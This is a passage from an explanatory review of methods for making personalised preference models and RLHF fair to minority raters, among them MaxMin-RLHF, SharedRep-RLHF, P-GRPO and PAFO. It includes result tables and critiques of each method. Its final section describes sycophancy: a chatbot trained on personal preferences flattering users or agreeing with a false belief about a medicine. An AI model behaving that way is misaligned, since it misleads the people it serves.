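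Reweighting can do more in a personalised model, because the extra weight may help the shared part of the model learn features it had ignored. Adding it to P-RLHF on Personal-LLM raised minority accuracy from 70.33% to 73.33% and majority accuracy from 89.29% to 90.12%. On DSP, it raised minority accuracy from 69.67% to 72.73% but lowered majority accuracy from 78.40% to 76.38%.

These tests don't show how much reweighting could help minority raters. Zhao and colleagues report the weight that gave the best majority accuracy while still improving fairness, and they tried no weight above 1.3. A larger weight might help the minority more, but it would make the model depend more on a few hundred comparisons and any mistakes in them.

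### Training for the worst-off group

Reweighting still adds the groups' losses together, so a large group can outweigh a small one. Chakraborty and colleagues remove group size from the objective. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, looks for the chatbot whose worst-off group does as well as possible:

maximise, over chatbots, the minimum over groups of (average score for the group) − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

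The method first learns a preference model for each group. It sorts raters into groups much as M²PC does, but places each rater in the group whose model best predicts their choices. It then finds the group whose model gives the chatbot's current replies the lowest average score, makes one PPO update to raise that score, and checks again which group's score is lowest.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 simulate three pairs of groups with opposing tastes and judge, on 50 prompts, whether each group would prefer the trained chatbot's replies to the original's. Averaged over the three pairs, the chatbot trained with the max-min method won 57% of the time for both groups. The chatbot trained on a pooled model, with ten majority users for every minority user, won 55% of the time for the majority and 45% for the minority.

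However, the max-min chatbots appear to have learned from groups of equal size, and the pooled model also did better with equal groups, winning 55% and 53%. On that fairer comparison, the max-min advantage for the second group shrinks from about 12 points to 4, a difference that could be chance with so few prompts.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested what happens when the worst-off group is also small. In its film-review experiment, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before max-min training brought it close to parity with the majority. Max-min training gives a small group full weight, but the preference model for that group has learned from very little data. The theoretical bound on that model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if a group supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons, the bound is ten times as large as it would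 be with the full dataset.

One remedy is for the preference model to learn a shared set of traits from everyone's data and a separate set of weights on those traits for each group. The model can then learn a trait such as conciseness from the whole dataset, and it needs a small group's data only to estimate that group's few weights.

The tests used film reviews and mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short texts, and the minority wanted texts that were mainly positive but also short. For mathematics, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority liked short ones and the minority liked detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score. The last row is for a chatbot trained on the groups' true scores instead of learned ones.

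| Minority share of the data | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True scores | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, separate models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own and was limited by the shared traits. The results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. Under max-min training, for example, the minority's mathematics score fell when its share of the data rose from 1% to 5%. Differences between training runs may account for some of this variation.

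Mukherjee and colleagues also prove an error bound for every group, however small, that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This seems too optimistic, because a group's weights can only come from its own comparisons. If a group had supplied just one comparison, nobody could tell how much its members cared about each trait. In both experiments, the two groups also had something in common, which favours the method.

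Max-min training has two other weaknesses that more data wouldn't fix, both of which come from comparing groups' average scores. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so an arbitrary shift in one group's scores can change which group counts as worst off. A developer can reduce this problem by measuring each group's gain over the reference model's replies, but the groups' scores may still differ in scale.

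The max-min rule can impose a large loss on the majority for a small gain to the minority. Suppose one chatbot satisfies 90% of the majority and 50% of the minority, while another satisfies 60% and 51%. The rule picks the second because its less satisfied group does better, even though the majority loses 30 percentage points and the minority gains one.

### Comparing replies with a group's past rewards

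Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, propose a smaller change to reinforcement learning. Their method, P-GRPO, changes how GRPO, the algorithm used to train P-GenRM, calculates each reply's advantage. GRPO compares the reply's reward with the rewards of the whole batch of replies to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − batch average) / batch standard deviation

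P-GRPO replaces the two batch statistics with running figures for the user's preference group, calculated over all the training so far.

GRPO and P-GRPO differ most when every reply in a batch gets the same reward. Suppose a group is hard to please, and only 10% of past replies earned a reward of 1 while the rest earned 0. The group's average is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.3. If the chatbot writes eight replies that all succeed, none is above the batch average, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0 and the chatbot learns nothing from them. P-GRPO gives each an advantage of (1 − 0.1) / 0.3 = 3, but it would do the same if all eight succeeded only because the prompt was easy.

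Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO suppresses some groups. In their example, groups with success rates of 10%, 50% and 90% have average absolute advantages of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6, so the middle group has the most influence on training. They say P-GRPO corrects this imbalance.

The arithmetic doesn't support that claim. For the group with a 10% success rate, P-GRPO gives successes an advantage of 3 and failures an advantage of −0.33. The average size of the advantage is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.6, the same as before. In the paper's equations, GRPO also compares only replies written for the same user, so the majority's rewards never enter a minority user's average. P-GRPO may help mainly because it lets the model learn from batches in which all the replies succeed or all fail.

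The method helped in the researchers' experiments. In one, Qwen3-8B predicted which of several films a user would watch next. The researchers divided users into clusters by age, gender and occupation and measured the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO with averages for each cluster in the current batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
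| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO was about four points more accurate than GRPO, a statistically significant difference. It reduced the gap between groups by much less, and using averages from the current batch reduced the gap just as much. VPL nearly matched P-GRPO's accuracy but almost doubled the gap, which fits its poor results for the minority on Personal-LLM.

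The gains disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random, so the clusters carry useful information. However, they describe demographic groups, not people with unusual tastes in films. In two further experiments, a language model rated P-GRPO's written replies above GRPO's in every cluster. That is encouraging for fairness, but the researchers don't report judgements from the users themselves.

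### Combining specialists in one model

Reweighting and max-min training both risk helping one group at another's expense. Zhao and colleagues aim for a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one group better off and no group worse off. Their method, Pareto Fairness Optimization (PAFO), trains a specialist for each group and then teaches a single model to imitate all of them:

1. Divide the training users into a majority and one or more minorities by support rate.
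2. Train a personalised model on everyone's comparisons. Because the majority dominates this data, the model serves as the majority's specialist.
3. Copy that model and continue training each copy on one minority's comparisons, to create the minority specialists.
4. Make a further copy of a minority specialist. This copy, called the student, will become the final model.
5. For each training comparison, have the specialist for that user's group predict how likely the user is to prefer the chosen reply. Train the student to match this probability as well as the user's actual choice.

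The last step is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's predictions. Its loss has two parts:

loss = α × (Bradley–Terry loss on the actual choice) + (1 − α) × (mismatch with the specialist's probability)

Suppose a specialist scores the chosen reply 1.5 points above the rejected one, which corresponds to an 82% probability that the chosen reply is preferred. If the student's gap is 0.2 points, its probability is 55%, and both parts of the loss push it up. Once the student's probability passes 82%, the second part pushes it back down, while the first keeps pushing it towards 100%. The student therefore learns the strength of a preference from the specialist's probability, as well as its direction.

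The student's input contains the user's embedding and some replies the user liked in the past, but no group label. In one DSP example, a user who likes literary writing asks what a successful job hunt requires, and the preferred answer rhymes. P-RLHF gave this answer a 2% chance of beating a plainer one, while PAFO gave it 66%.

On Personal-LLM, accuracy rose for both groups, from P-RLHF's 70.33% to 75.00% for the minority (14 more correct predictions out of 300) and from 89.29% to 91.06% for the majority (30 more out of 1,700). The minority's gain could be chance. Minority accuracy on DSP rose from 69.67% to 74.47%, or about 72 more correct predictions out of 1,500, and the larger sample makes this firmer evidence.

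Part of the improvement may come from extra training. When the student learned only from the majority's specialist, both groups still gained one point on Personal-LLM, but the minority gained nothing on DSP. Most of the minority's improvement therefore seems to depend on having its own specialist.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a proof that their training moves the model in roughly the direction that benefits every group. The proof assumes that each specialist always gives the chosen reply at least as high a probability as the student does. Specialists make mistakes, so this assumption won't hold for every comparison, and the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

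### Three ways to judge the same models

Whether a model is fair depends on how the developer weighs one group's gains against another's losses. The table compares the Personal-LLM results under three standards. The population average counts every user equally, so the minority has 15% of the weight. The last row shows the results of using P-RLHF for majority users and the specialist for minority users.

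| Model | Minority | Majority | Population average | Worst group | Pareto improvement over P-RLHF? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 86.45% | 70.33% | – |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.33% | 90.12% | 87.60% | 73.33% | Yes |
| Minority specialist for everyone | 86.67% | 74.47% | 76.30% | 74.47% | No |
| PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 88.65% | 75.00% | Yes |
| A different model for each group | 86.67% | 89.29% | 88.90% | 86.67% | Yes |

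Whether to use the minority specialist for everyone depends on the standard. Its average is ten points below P-RLHF's, but its worst group does four points better, so a developer following the max-min rule would choose it over P-RLHF. PAFO beats both on all three standards. Its lead over reweighting is smaller, at five minority predictions out of 300.

For the minority, PAFO is still nearly 12 points less accurate than the specialist. Zhao and colleagues accept this because their goal is to raise accuracy for the minority as much as possible without lowering it for the majority. They argue that separate models are impractical, since a developer usually doesn't know a user's group after deployment.

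That argument is weak for users who were in the training data. PAFO needs their IDs to find their embeddings, and the developer already knows their groups from calculating their support rates. Storage needn't be a problem either, because the researchers train with LoRA, so the specialists could share one base model. Using a different model for each group would then give the minority 86.67% accuracy and keep the majority's accuracy at its P-RLHF level.

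Separate models are riskier when the developer has to guess each user's group. If the guess is wrong for 10% of users in each group, the minority's accuracy is still about 85%, but the majority's falls to 87.8%, below its level under P-RLHF. The population average drops below PAFO's once about 2% of guesses are wrong. A developer could use separate models for users whose group is clear and PAFO for everyone else.

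Strictly requiring a Pareto improvement can rule out a very good trade. On DSP, PAFO raised minority accuracy from the pooled model's 31.47% to 74.47%, while majority accuracy fell from 78.76% to 78.72%, or about four predictions out of 8,500. That small loss means the change is not strictly a Pareto improvement, though few people would turn down a 43-point gain for that reason. Developers can avoid this problem by deciding before the test how large a loss they will ignore.

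The rule can also approve changes that do little for fairness. A change that raised accuracy from 89% to 99% for the majority and from 70% to 71% for the minority would pass, even though the gap between them would grow from 19 to 28 points. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. DSP has three minority styles, but the published minority accuracy combines them, so accuracy could have fallen for one style while rising for the other two.

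Measures of inequality have the opposite weakness. Zhao and colleagues report two, the coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient, and both are zero when the model is equally accurate for all users. A model that was right 60% of the time for every user would score perfectly on both, even though it served everyone badly. The researchers rightly advise reading these measures together with accuracy.

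### Costs that fall on every user

Personalisation can also make a preference model worse at things all users need, which Dong and colleagues call the "personalization tax". They measure it with RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two replies higher in ordinary chat, reasoning and safety. Personalisation reduced performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%. If a pooled model recognised the safer reply in 90% of cases, a 20% loss would reduce that to 72%, or to 70% if the loss is in percentage points.

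This is the largest reported decline, and it is for preference models built on Llama-2-7B, which is now an old model. A likely cause is that people's choices about style contain little information about safety or correct reasoning, so a model can lose those skills while it learns someone's taste. To limit the damage, a developer could mix in safety and reasoning comparisons that have the same answer for every user.

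Any ability a model loses through personalisation also matters for fairness. PAFO improves prediction for both groups on Personal-LLM, but Zhao and colleagues measure only how accurately it predicts users' choices and how evenly that accuracy is spread. If the model also became worse at recognising unsafe replies, everyone could be worse off overall.

Personalisation is also difficult for new users, because a model can't have learned an embedding for someone it has never seen. P-RLHF trains on each comparison in two ways, once with the user's embedding and once with a generic one. New users get the generic embedding, which is trained on everyone's comparisons, so the model behaves much like a pooled one. New users with unusual preferences therefore start with a model that reflects the majority's tastes.

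Dong and colleagues tested how well methods adapt when a new user has supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons, though many people will never provide even 30. Methods such as GPO, which learn during training how to adapt from a few examples, adapted better. But GPO and VPL also served minorities worst on Personal-LLM, while P-RLHF protects known minority users and adapts less well to new ones. A developer should therefore measure performance for new minority users separately, since an average over all newcomers would mostly reflect the majority.

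Past replies that the user liked can fill part of the gap. Adding examples to the input improved accuracy in the PAFO experiments, and the first example helped much more than the second.

Rezk and colleagues found a mismatch between accurate prediction and good replies, which may also affect minority raters. Experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues show something similar for one pair of simulated groups. The table gives the pooled model's accuracy for the minority and how often the minority preferred the resulting chatbot to the original.

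| Majority users per minority user | Prediction accuracy for the minority | Minority win rate of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 52% |
| 2 | 49% | 44% |
| 6 | 45% | 48% |
| 10 | 42% | 45% |

Prediction accuracy fell by 28 points from the first row to the last, but the win rate fell by 7 points, and not steadily. With 50 prompts, each win rate could easily be off by several points, so the last three rows can't show which chatbot was best. A five-point improvement in minority accuracy, like PAFO's, might make no noticeable difference to the replies. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on automatic measures, and only minority raters who read the replies can judge whether they notice a difference.

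### Preferences that a model shouldn't follow

All of these methods treat a user's choice as the right answer. That is reasonable for length or tone, but it can encourage sycophancy, where a chatbot tells people what they want to hear. Zhao and colleagues list sycophancy as a known bias of preference models and warn that a personalised model may learn harmful preferences more effectively than a pooled one.

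Suppose 30% of users hold a false belief about a medicine and prefer replies that agree with it, while the other 70% prefer a correction. A pooled model scores the correction higher for everyone, whereas an accurate personalised model scores agreement higher for the 30%. By every measure in this section, that would count as a gain for a neglected minority, and max-min training would make the chatbot even more likely to agree with them.

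Pooling preferences does not prevent flattery when most users prefer agreement. If 70% do, training on the pooled model makes the chatbot flatter everyone, whereas personalisation would at least spare the 30% who want the truth.

Wang and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour may be better than personalisation for factual information and in safety-critical uses. They also warn that personalisation can reduce people's exposure to other views and help bad actors target misinformation. They recommend that users be able to see which preference group they are in, change it or opt out of personalisation. These controls would also help people whom the system has put in the wrong group.

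A developer who wants to enforce a fixed safety standard shouldn't just add a safety score to the score for personal fit, because a strong preference could then outweigh a serious risk. Suppose a harmful reply scores 10 for personal fit and 1 for safety, while a safe reply scores 5 for each. The harmful reply wins by 11 to 10. If the developer first removes every reply that scores below 4 for safety, the safe reply wins however much the user prefers the harmful one.

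Deciding what the fixed standard should cover is harder. Preferences about length, format and warmth mostly affect the user alone, so there is little reason to override them. The case for overriding a preference is much stronger when following it would endanger other people or require a false statement. Many cases fall in between, such as a user who wants harsh criticism of their work, or one who wants political arguments from only one side.

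Strict standards can also bring back the problem that personalisation was meant to solve. They depend on judgements of what is toxic or unsafe, which vary between groups, as Ali and colleagues found for men and women. A safety score from a pooled model will mostly reflect the majority's view of what is offensive.

The developer can check how often the safety filter removes replies that each group rated highly. If it removes 2% of the majority's favourites but 15% of the minority's, people from both groups should read the removed replies and judge whether they are dangerous or merely unfamiliar to the majority.
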